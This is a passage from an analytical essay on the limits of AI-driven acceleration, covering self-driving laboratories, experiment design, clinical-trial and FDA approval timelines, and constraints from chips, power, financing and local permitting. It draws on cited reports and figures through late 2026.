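This 40 percent saving is impressive, but it's unclear how much of it came from GPT-5. Smith and colleagues took the older recipe's results from the published paper instead of rerunning it with their own materials. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after Ginkgo's staff improved the extract and the DNA, and the team gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the older recipe. The gain may also be fairly specific to the test protein. When the team tried one of its top mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts visible on a standard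 gel.

In materials science, *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for a catalyst that uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. The team tested 30 catalysts in parallel in two hours and used machine learning to choose what to try next. It found a record-setting catalyst in 5 weeks, instead of an estimated 60. Nobody ran the 60-week version, so the twelvefold speedup depends on that estimate. *The convergent laboratory* credits both automation and the human expertise that the team built into the learning process.

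A robot that works all 168 hours of the week gets at most 4.2 times as much done as an equally fast person who works 40. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites a projection that self-driving laboratories will speed up discovery 10 to 100 times. The projection attributes a factor of 2 to 3 to continuous operation, 2 to robotics, 5 to 20 to better choice of experiments and up to 100 to more intensive processes. The highest figures multiply to 12,000, so the projected maximum of 100 is consistent with these figures only if most of the gains don't combine.

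Whole projects have sped up much less. The same review reports that a protein engineering project using AI took six months, including shipping, when such projects usually take six to twelve. It also cites a company whose cloud laboratory runs experiments remotely for customers. The company claims to produce publication-quality data in 24 hours instead of three months, about 90 times faster, but by its own figures, customers' time to publication only halved, from almost two years to one.

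Fast experiments also don't help much if researchers can't agree on what they found. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had run 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted. Chemistry World reported that a critique by other researchers concluded that none of the 41 was new. A correction to the paper followed, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. The dispute over the results lasted much longer than the experiments.

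### Learning more from each experiment

These examples mostly add machines to the work of ordinary experimenters. People who expect laboratory bottlenecks to give way often argue that a much better experimenter would need far fewer experiments. Simple arithmetic shows why this could matter a lot.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, and a test can show whether that gene is in any chosen group. Testing the genes one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, while testing half of the remaining genes each time takes about ten. No method can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, however clever the experimenter, because nine results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

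The ten tests can also run at the same time. The experimenter numbers the genes in binary and makes one group for each digit, containing the genes that have a 1 in that place. The ten results together give the gene's number in binary. If a test takes a week, careful design has cut almost ten years of waiting to one week without speeding up any test. An AI that could use existing papers to rule out all but 30 of the genes would reduce the number of tests to five, but the wait would still be a week.

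Real biology is rarely this simple, because tests can give wrong results and several genes may act together. Good scientists also already use group testing, so an AI should be compared with them, not with someone who tests genes one by one. How much an AI would improve on their work is an empirical question.

To test whether gains in machine intelligence are still replacing laboratory work, researchers would have to give different experimenters the same robots, materials and goal. The experimenters could include a human expert, a standard statistical method, random choice, and several generations of AI models. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two suitable measures. The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result, and the enhancement factor compares how good their results are. If each new generation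 of AI needed far fewer experiments than the last, intelligence would still be replacing laboratory work. Researchers would also need to count rounds of experiments, because a method that needs half as many experiments but the same number of rounds may not finish any sooner.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compares AI agents in a small test with Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that weighs how promising an experiment looks against how uncertain its result is. The task, mixing colors, is easy to repeat but probably too simple to reveal much about biology, where the experimenter often doesn't know which ingredients matter.

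The evidence from harder tasks is thin and mixed. In the first three rounds at Ginkgo, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, ranked GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low rankings, and costs kept falling in later rounds when the team picked among valid designs at random. GPT-5 had still proposed all of these designs, so this is evidence only about the ranking. In Anthropic's test, the generally weaker of two models designed proteins that bound TNFα, an important target for anti-inflammatory drugs, while the stronger one failed for reasons Anthropic doesn't know.

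### Slow outcomes, rare events and single instruments

Even an ideal experimenter would sometimes have to wait for scarce instruments. The world has one Large Hadron Collider and one James Webb Space Telescope, and astronomers request several times more hours on the telescope than are available. AI can help them choose what to observe and get more out of old data, but the number of hours in a year is fixed. Building a second instrument would take money and many years.

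Showing that an event is rare takes a large sample. If a company tests n batteries and none catches fire, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 catches fire, it has to test about 30,000 without a fire. It can test them all at once if it can pay for them, so how long this takes depends mostly on money, unless the fires start only after years of use.

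Engineers can sometimes speed up tests of materials that wear out slowly. Metal can crack after many small loads, and a machine that applies 20 loads a second needs 19 months to apply a billion. Ultrasonic machines apply about 20,000 a second and finish in 14 hours. But rapid loading can heat the metal and leaves little time for corrosion, so engineers still need slow tests to check when the faster results are reliable.

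Experiments on aging are harder to speed up. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, and a study of whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long no matter how many mice it uses. AI might find an early sign of lifespan in the blood, which researchers could measure instead, by searching stored samples from animals whose lifespans are already known. But a drug might improve that sign without lengthening life, and researchers can rule that out only by giving animals the drug and waiting to see how long they live.

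## Clinical trials and drug approval

A drug that works in mice may not work in people, so a company has to test it in people before selling it. In the United States, the company normally does this in three phases. In Phase 1, it tries out doses and looks for harm in a few dozen people. In Phase 2, it looks for signs of benefit in a few hundred, and in Phase 3 it tests a larger group to check whether the benefit is real. The company then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the drug.

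The median time from a drug's first human trial to its approval was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and collects data on them. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported medians of 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, so there is no sign yet that AI has made the whole process faster. But companies designed many of those trials before the strongest models existed.

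### Where the years go

Preparing for the first human trial takes about 31 months on average, according to *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a cost model built for the US government. This includes early research, refining the compound, testing it in animals and getting the FDA's go-ahead. Biology limits how fast the animal studies can go, and making a clean batch of the drug takes money and equipment. A company can start its trial 30 days after filing unless the FDA objects, but the rules also affect how much work comes before the filing. The FDA (2026) says that some companies have submitted more manufacturing data than it needs at this stage, and that they could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what it requires.

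Recruiting patients took a median of more than 16 months per trial in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026). Hospitals must sign contracts, ethics boards must approve the plan, and doctors must find patients who qualify and are willing. Most of this depends on people and money, because a company can usually recruit faster by paying for more hospitals. The limit is natural only when a disease is so rare that there are few patients to find. AI could search medical records for people who qualify, but those people would still have to consent.

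Biology determines how long a disease takes to respond. An infection may clear in days, while a drug to prevent dementia may need years. A company can still shorten some of these waits by paying to enroll more patients. Suppose a trial of a heart drug needs 300 heart attacks before statisticians can tell whether the drug prevents them, and 2 percent of the patients have one each year. With 5,000 patients the trial takes three years, and with 15,000 it takes one. But the company has to recruit the extra 10,000 people, and a one-year trial can't reveal a harm that appears in the third year.

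The FDA's review takes 16 months on average in Sertkaya and Berger's model. This includes the time companies spend answering questions and amending their applications, so it is longer than the FDA's own targets of about ten months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one. Rules and staffing determine the length of the review. Much of the work is reading and analysis, so AI could probably speed it up more directly than any other part of the process.

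Time also passes between trials, while companies study the results, raise money and plan what to do next. These gaps grew by three months, according to the latest figures from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of IQVIA. None of that time is biologically necessary, although companies use some of it to decide whether to continue.

### What instant discovery would save

In Sertkaya and Berger's model, the three trial phases last 28, 34 and 38 months, but they overlap. Phase 2 starts about 17 months after Phase 1 starts, Phase 3 starts about 27 months after that, and the company applies for approval about 26 months later. With preparation and review added, a successful drug takes 117 months, or just under ten years.

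| What changes | Time to approval | Speed compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 117 months | 1 |
| Half of the work before human trials becomes instant | 102 months | 1.15 times |
| All of the work before human trials becomes instant | 86 months | 1.36 times |
| The review takes two months | 103 months | 1.14 times |
| Phases 2 and 3 each recruit in 8 months instead of 16 | 101 months at best | 1.16 times |
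| Instant preparation, short review and fast recruiting together | 56 months at best | 2.1 times |

Making all the work before human trials instant would save a little over a quarter of the total time. This overstates what AI is likely to save, because that work includes animal studies. If human trials and review take ten years, as in IQVIA's figures, the saving falls to about a fifth.

However, the model may understate how long discovery takes, because *Drug Development* measures time from roughly when chemists first make the compound. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a median of 13.5 years from first financing to approval for nine American startups that developed biological drugs on their own. About five of those years came before Phase 1, and removing them would make the process about 1.6 times as fast. The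 sample is very small, and some of the companies had a drug in trials before they raised any money.

Rentosertib was discovered quickly but is going through ordinary clinical trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the drug, a potential treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, and the protein it acts on. By the company's account, it took about 18 months to get from the protein to a candidate drug, and the first human trials began around the start of 2022. In one Phase 2 trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks each, but the trial lasted more than a year. Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in Phase 3. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which would bring the total time for human testing and review to around eight years.

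### Why research became less productive

Developing a new drug has also become much more expensive. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law spelled backwards. They thought the decline had several causes. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good old ones, many of them now cheap, and regulators have grown more cautious. Companies also came to rely on screening enormous numbers of compounds with laboratory tests that often predicted poorly what would happen in patients.

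The decline stopped around 2010, partly because, as Teslo argued, genetic evidence improved and companies shifted toward cancers and rare diseases. AI might provide more genetic evidence. But companies can't keep gaining by moving to diseases with easier rules, because most patients have other diseases.

Most of the money goes to drugs that fail. At Sertkaya and Berger's success rates, about one in eight drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches the market. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, put the share at only 7.9 percent for 2011 to 2020. Phase 2, the first good test of whether a drug works, is the hardest to pass, and only 36 percent of drugs advance from it to Phase 3.

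AI-discovered drugs have done well in Phase 1 but not clearly better than others in Phase 2. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase 1, compared with about 60 percent of all drugs in the government model. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded, but with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The pattern would make sense if AI has become good at designing safe molecules that behave predictably in the body but is not yet much better at identifying which biological process to target.

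More recent data look somewhat better. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes "a tantalizing benefit" for programs that use AI, which the IQVIA Institute found among smaller, newer companies. It is hard to know how much of this benefit comes from AI, because early adopters may also choose better-understood diseases, and a program can count as using AI even if AI did not find the drug.

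### What the Covid-19 vaccines skipped

Clinical development of the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took eight months. The median for infectious-disease medicines and vaccines in Europe was 7.3 years, according to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*.

Discovering a Covid-19 vaccine was already quick. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine nine weeks later. Years of earlier work on mRNA and related coronaviruses helped make this speed possible. After that, most of the time saved came from overlapping the remaining steps. Pfizer and BioNTech combined their trial phases into one continuous trial, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a finished application.

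The American government's Operation Warp Speed removed much of the financial risk. It committed more than $10 billion, and companies built factories and made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A company spending its own money would normally wait for the Phase 3 result, because most candidates fail and their doses would have to be thrown away. Federal law also protected the manufacturers from most injury claims.

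Pfizer's Covid vaccine trial still involved some waiting. The two doses were three weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only infections that began at least a week after the second. Pfizer then had to wait for people to get sick. By the final analysis, 170 of about 43,000 participants had caught Covid, 162 of them in the placebo group. With a tenth as much virus around, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long. The FDA also wanted a median of two months' safety data after the last dose. Completing the whole process in two months, which Amodei thinks would arguably have been enough, would probably have required giving up most of that follow-up or deliberately infecting volunteers.

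Covid-19 is good evidence that companies can overlap steps and build factories early if someone else bears the risk, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary drugs. A government can't pay for factories for every candidate in Phase 1, and a slowly progressing disease doesn't produce 170 cases in a few months.

### Reviews in two months

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced a voucher program and promised selected drugs a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. To qualify, a product had to serve a national priority, such as meeting a large medical need, lowering prices or bringing manufacturing to the United States. Reviewers would read parts of the application as they came in, then discuss their recommendation with senior officials. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page says the usual standards for safety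 and effectiveness still apply.

The FDA kept to the schedule at first, approving the first four products within two months, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. One was a combination of two cancer drugs that had cut the risk of death from any cause by 54 percent in a Phase 3 trial in patients with multiple myeloma. The FDA took four months to review bitopertin, a drug for a rare disease that makes skin extremely sensitive to light, and then refused to approve it. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, took the refusal as a sign that a voucher didn't guarantee approval. McGovern (2026) reported in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual.

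These results don't show that the FDA could review every new drug this fast. The first approval was for an extended-release antibiotic that the FDA had originally approved in 2002, and the fourth was for a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy. Reviewers already knew a lot about both. In *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School told PBS that the agency lacked the resources to do its normal detailed review in one to two months. American Action Forum warned in *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that other applications may have to wait longer if the agency moves experienced reviewers onto the voucher drugs.

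According to the same analysis, the program had a legal problem because Congress never explicitly created it. Companies also complained that they couldn't tell how the FDA chose recipients, and some vouchers went to companies that had agreed to cut prices. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, called the program "the worst of both worlds" in Kuntz (2026), *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*. She thought it risked political influence for little practical benefit, since many of the drugs might have qualified for older fast-track programs.

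Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the program, though the health department denies this. According to McGovern, career scientists have taken back control of the schedule for the nine drugs still waiting. A commissioner was able to shorten reviews without new technology or a new law, which also made the change easy to undo. AI that checked data and reran analyses might make short reviews possible for many more drugs, but someone would still have to decide how far to trust the AI.

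Even a permanent version would have a limited effect, because cutting nine months from a ten-year process makes it only about 8 percent faster. Those nine months would still matter a great deal to a patient with pancreatic cancer.

### One trial instead of two

The FDA has traditionally wanted two convincing trials before it approves a drug. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that the agency would now normally accept one, supported by other evidence such as an understanding of how the drug works. At the time, Vinay Prasad ran the FDA center that regulates vaccines and gene therapies.

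The case for two trials is statistical. By the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of looking effective in one trial, and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of looking effective in two. Prasad and Makary replied that this matters less now that companies rarely test compounds without good reason to expect an effect. They also argued that two badly designed trials can be worse than one good one. A second trial typically costs between $30 million and $150 million.

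How much a second trial adds depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 do, and a trial detects 90 percent of those. After one trial, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. After two trials, 81 good drugs and probably no useless ones pass. If 500 of the 1,000 work, fewer than 3 percent of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless. An AI that was good at picking candidates could therefore make a second trial less necessary, if regulators had reason to trust its picks.

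The FDA used similar reasoning in draft guidance from June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the agency would accept weaker statistical evidence when a drug already seemed likely to work and might demand stronger evidence when it didn't. The single trial would also have to be particularly persuasive and reflect American medical practice.

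The FDA's one-trial policy may make only a modest difference in practice. In 2024, 66 percent of the new drugs approved by the agency's main drug center already relied on one trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Most of the change would be in common conditions such as diabetes, where Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official, warned that one trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks. She also advised companies that had agreed on two trials with the FDA, and could afford them, to keep to that plan because the agency had recently gone back on other agreements. When companies would have run both trials at the same time, dropping one saves a lot of money but not necessarily much time.

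### Treatments for one patient

Some diseases are so rare that even one ordinary trial is impossible. Baby KJ was born in 2024 with a faulty gene that let ammonia build up in his blood. When he was about six months old, doctors in Philadelphia gave him the first dose of a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. The FDA had taken only a week to allow it. Nearly every step, including the design, safety tests and manufacturing, was fast because many people dropped other work to help one child.

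In November 2025 Prasad and Makary proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for similar treatments. A company could win approval without a randomized trial by showing that its therapy acts on the cause of the disease and that patients improve. The FDA's draft guidance, issued in February 2026, concentrates on gene editing and RNA-based treatments. According to BioSpace, companies still don't know what studies they would have to do after approval or how long they would be protected from competitors.

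Evidence from a few patients is most convincing when a disease has one known cause and patients never get better on their own, because even a few recoveries are then hard to explain by luck. It is weaker when symptoms come and go. Experience with one treatment also doesn't always carry over to the next. In June 2025 the FDA let Sarepta Therapeutics reuse data about the virus that carries its gene therapies into cells. The agency withdrew that permission weeks later, citing three patient deaths.

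The pathway's legal status is also uncertain. In July 2026, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said that policies announced in journal articles, including this pathway, are not official policy (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*). The draft guidance still exists, but a company may want something firmer before it spends millions on a treatment for a handful of children.

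### Faster first trials, in America and China

The health department announced Operation TrialBlazer in June 2026, partly because the United States was losing early trials to China and Australia. Besides the clearer manufacturing rules, it includes a pilot program in which companies work with universities or other research institutions and send the FDA their data in stages. This is meant to settle problems before the formal filing, so that the FDA has less reason to put a trial on hold. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reports that the pilot began on September 15. It is too new to show how much time it saves.

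In Bilodeau (2026), *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, Francisco Beca, the chief medical officer of an AI trial company, supported the plan but doubted that it would do much by itself. He argued that companies often design their trials poorly, and that regulators can't fix this by moving faster. Improving trial design is a promising use for AI, which could simulate a trial many times before anyone enrolls, though Beca's company sells that kind of service.

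Much of China's speed in clinical trials comes from small trials that doctors start themselves. A hospital's ethics committee can let its doctors try certain experimental treatments on a few patients without the national approval that a company's trial would need. Large Chinese hospitals also see so many patients that recruiting is often quick. The formal approval process isn't obviously faster than the American one. Since 2018 a company has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and the regulator now aims for 30 for some drugs.

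Teslo regards China as a natural experiment in what faster trials can do. Chinese companies now account for more than half of the drugs that big Western companies license, up from none a decade ago. But China also gained money, trained scientists and government support over the same years, so faster trials can't explain the whole increase. Companies may also be limited in how far they can rely on Chinese data. If the FDA wants a single trial to reflect American practice, companies will probably still need American patients in Phase 3.

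### Whether trials will matter more as AI improves

Teslo expects AI to make trials and regulation a bigger constraint on medicine than ever. Billions of dollars are going into speeding up the research that comes before human trials, but each promising candidate then needs about seven years of trials, and a successful drug costs more than a billion dollars. If AI produces ten times as many good candidates, they will compete for the same patients, hospitals and money. Teslo also argues that slow trials hold back AI itself, because trials produce the human data that would train better models. Investors put less money into diseases where trials take longer, so long trials can keep some drugs from being tested at all.

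AI could reduce the number of trial participants needed per approved drug by choosing better candidates. Based on Sertkaya and Berger's averages, a drug that reaches approval needs about 2,100 participants, but the industry uses about 5,300 for every approval because most drugs fail. If AI chose only drugs that would succeed, the same number of participants would yield about 2.5 times as many new drugs. This estimate assumes that failed drugs go through as many trials in each phase as successful ones, so it probably overstates the gain. Patients would benefit greatly, but each drug would still take as long as before.

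More effective drugs could also shorten trials. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. There is some evidence of this in cancer medicine. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that drugs developed for patients with particular biological markers spent a median of 59 months in clinical development, compared with 94 for other cancer drugs. The FDA's review took six months for both. The comparison was not randomized, and the targeted drugs may have gone to patients with fewer alternatives, but a difference of almost three years is large enough to take seriously.

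Trials can also save time by measuring an early sign of benefit, called a surrogate, instead of waiting for the outcome patients care about. The FDA has allowed this for serious diseases since 1992, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. Drugs approved this way finish clinical development about three years sooner, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Prasad and Makary give the example of imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Deaths from the disease then fell enough to show up in national statistics.

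Other surrogates have misled doctors badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial later found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. The June 2026 draft guidance gives preference to real outcomes over surrogates where those outcomes can feasibly be measured, which could make this route harder to use.

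AI could look for better surrogates in the records of old trials. This should work best for diseases with many finished trials, such as common cancers. Few drugs have worked for dementia or aging, so there are hardly any examples of a treatment changing both the early sign and the final outcome. Researchers would have to run some of the long trials first.

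## Capital, construction, electricity and permits

A company with an approved drug or a finished chip design still has to manufacture it, which often requires a new factory. Someone has to finance the factory, get permission to build it, order the machines, put up the building and connect it to electricity. Natural processes account for very little of the time this takes. Concrete needs about four weeks to reach its design strength, but most of the other waits come from money, equipment and people's decisions.

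Some of these steps overlap. If a developer starts 18 months of data center construction and a five-year grid connection process on the same day, using robots to finish the building in six months would only leave it empty for an extra year.

### How long each piece takes

A data center can be ready in less than the year or two that Amodei gives. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. It moved into an empty factory and ran gas-fueled generators instead of waiting for the grid to supply all its power. Prospect magazine reported that nearby residents worry about the generators' effects on their health.

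Chip factories take longer to build. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University found that factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to production in the United States, and 584 in Japan. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. These durations are typical of large industrial projects. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, give an average of 25.6 months for manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million.

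The wait for a gas turbine, the main machine in a gas power plant, is now about five years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article about a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Prospect puts it at five to seven years. An order spends most of that time in a queue, because orders jumped 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and manufacturers are cautious about adding factories. They have some reason for caution, since American turbine orders boomed around 2000 and then collapsed, and a factory built for a boom can stand idle for years afterwards.

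New transmission lines are even slower. The IEA estimated in 2025 that they take four to eight years in advanced economies, and some take much longer. In 2006, developers proposed SunZia, a roughly 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, but they didn't start building it until 2023. They planned to finish construction in under three years, so choosing a route and getting permission to use it took most of the time.

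| What a project may have to wait for | Usual wait | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-end memory for AI chips | 1 to 2 years | Full factories |
| A data center | 1 to 2 years | Construction and power |
| A large transformer | 2 to 3 years | Full factories |
| A chip factory | 2 to 3½ years | Construction |
| A gas turbine | 5 to 7 years | Full factories |
| A new transmission line | 4 to 8 years, sometimes far more | Permits and landowners |

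A transmission line therefore usually takes longer to get than anything else a project may need, and a gas turbine takes the longest of the items a company can simply order. A project that needs neither can finish in a fraction of the time, so developers try hard to avoid both.

### Chips and power in late 2026

AI computing power has grown quickly despite these waits. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since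 August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run AI agents grew by 4.6 times in a year while computing power grew by 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore support almost 80 percent more agent work than a year before. Designing better hardware is mostly thinking, so intelligence can replace some construction here, but factories still have to make the new chips before the gain is available.

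A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, according to Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. But Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids the real bottleneck, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in. Both shortages are probably real, with memory limiting the world's supply of AI chips and power limiting where companies can switch them on. If power were already the tighter limit everywhere, chip sales would be unlikely to keep growing this fast.

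Higher spending has so far done little to raise forecasts of data centers' electricity use. Capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise another 75 percent in 2026. Yet the IEA's central projection for data centers' electricity use in 2030 stayed close to the one it had made a year earlier, at about 950 terawatt-hours, compared with 485 in 2025. By November 2026 it expected roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, attributes the small change to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. Electricity use is an imperfect measure of computing capacity, since new chips do more with each unit of electricity. Still, much of the money is probably going to higher prices and to projects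 held up in queues.

In its November outlook, the IEA cited grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as constraints. Planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can now supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Companies won't build all of them. Developers often apply for connections in several places and build in one, so the connection queue overstates demand.

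Some of the grid delay could be avoided without building new lines. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centers, are waiting in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of them to connect in the near term. A grid has to meet demand in the few peak hours of the year, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. If a data center agrees to use less power during peak hours, the grid operator can connect it before expanding the grid. AI could help by predicting those hours and moving computing work to other times or places, but regulators and grid companies first have to offer contracts for this kind of flexible connection.

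Developers in the United States are also trying to bypass the grid by burning gas on site. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of these projects, and satellite images show that about a fifth have started clearing land or building. This is expensive because a data center with its own plant needs spare generators, while the grid has hundreds of power plants to draw on if one fails. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than they use. They also join the same queue for turbines. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030 but isn't convinced that this route is any faster for large numbers of them.

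### Who pays, and who might stop

A single large AI data center puts tens of billions of dollars at risk. Epoch AI puts the cost of the 1.1-gigawatt data center that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion. Morales reports that companies are planning 93 large AI sites totaling about 50 gigawatts. At the same price per gigawatt, they would cost about $1.6 trillion.

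Even the richest companies can no longer pay for this out of income. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The rest has to come from lenders and investors, who can change their minds much faster than a builder can finish a site. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In one circular arrangement, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips, so trouble at either company quickly spreads to the other.

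Investors became more nervous that autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Lack of demand doesn't seem to explain the declines, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

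A fall in share prices doesn't immediately stop construction, because companies have already ordered most of the equipment for sites that will open in 2027. If the fall does slow construction, the effect will probably appear a year or two later. Financing can become a bottleneck, or stop being one, within a week as lenders' confidence changes. But turbine makers would have to build new factories, and for that they need confidence that lasts for a decade.

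### Neighbors and land-use rules

Data center developers in the United States usually need local officials to approve the land use, and often need separate permits for water, noise and backup generators. Opponents can crowd public hearings, vote out the council or sue. According to Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025.

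In Prince William County, Virginia, officials rezoned about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield for one of the largest data center complexes in the world. In August 2025 a judge voided the decision because the county hadn't properly advertised the hearings. An AI that checked every notice might have prevented this mistake, but opponents can use the same AI to find mistakes, and they need only one, so cheap legal work could easily make such disputes longer.

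In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado went through the largest industries and argued that obstacles like these could keep AI from raising productivity much. Housing costs in big American cities depend mainly on land-use policy, which is decided through local politics. Solar farms, pipelines and transmission lines face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In transportation, Dourado pointed to the ban on supersonic flight over land and the government's opposition to smaller crews on freight trains. Computers and the internet hadn't removed any of these obstacles, and he saw no reason to think that AI would. He expected AI to transform media, which doesn't need environmental reviews, but media is only about 2 percent of the world economy.

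Data centers are a partial test of this argument, and so far local politics has held them back less than it has held back housing. AI data center capacity more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's satellite tracking. Data centers bring in a lot of property tax and add no children to the local schools. If one county refuses, the developer can try another, while people who work in San Francisco can't easily live in Wyoming. But developers' choice of location has limits. Kauf notes that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

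In the LessWrong discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, one participant accepted that Dourado's industries might stagnate but estimated that the chip industry could speed up the whole economy on its own if it grew fast enough. It would have to grow 30 percent a year to become the main source of faster growth by around 2040, or 100 percent a year to do so by around 2030. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means high rents and fast growth could coexist. But chips need electricity, so an industry growing this fast would soon run into Dourado's second obstacle.

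Decisions can also change suddenly without any advance in AI. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the 52-year-old ban on supersonic flight over land. Dourado's argument is stronger as a claim that better technology won't remove these obstacles by itself than as a prediction that they will stay.

### How fast machines could build more machines

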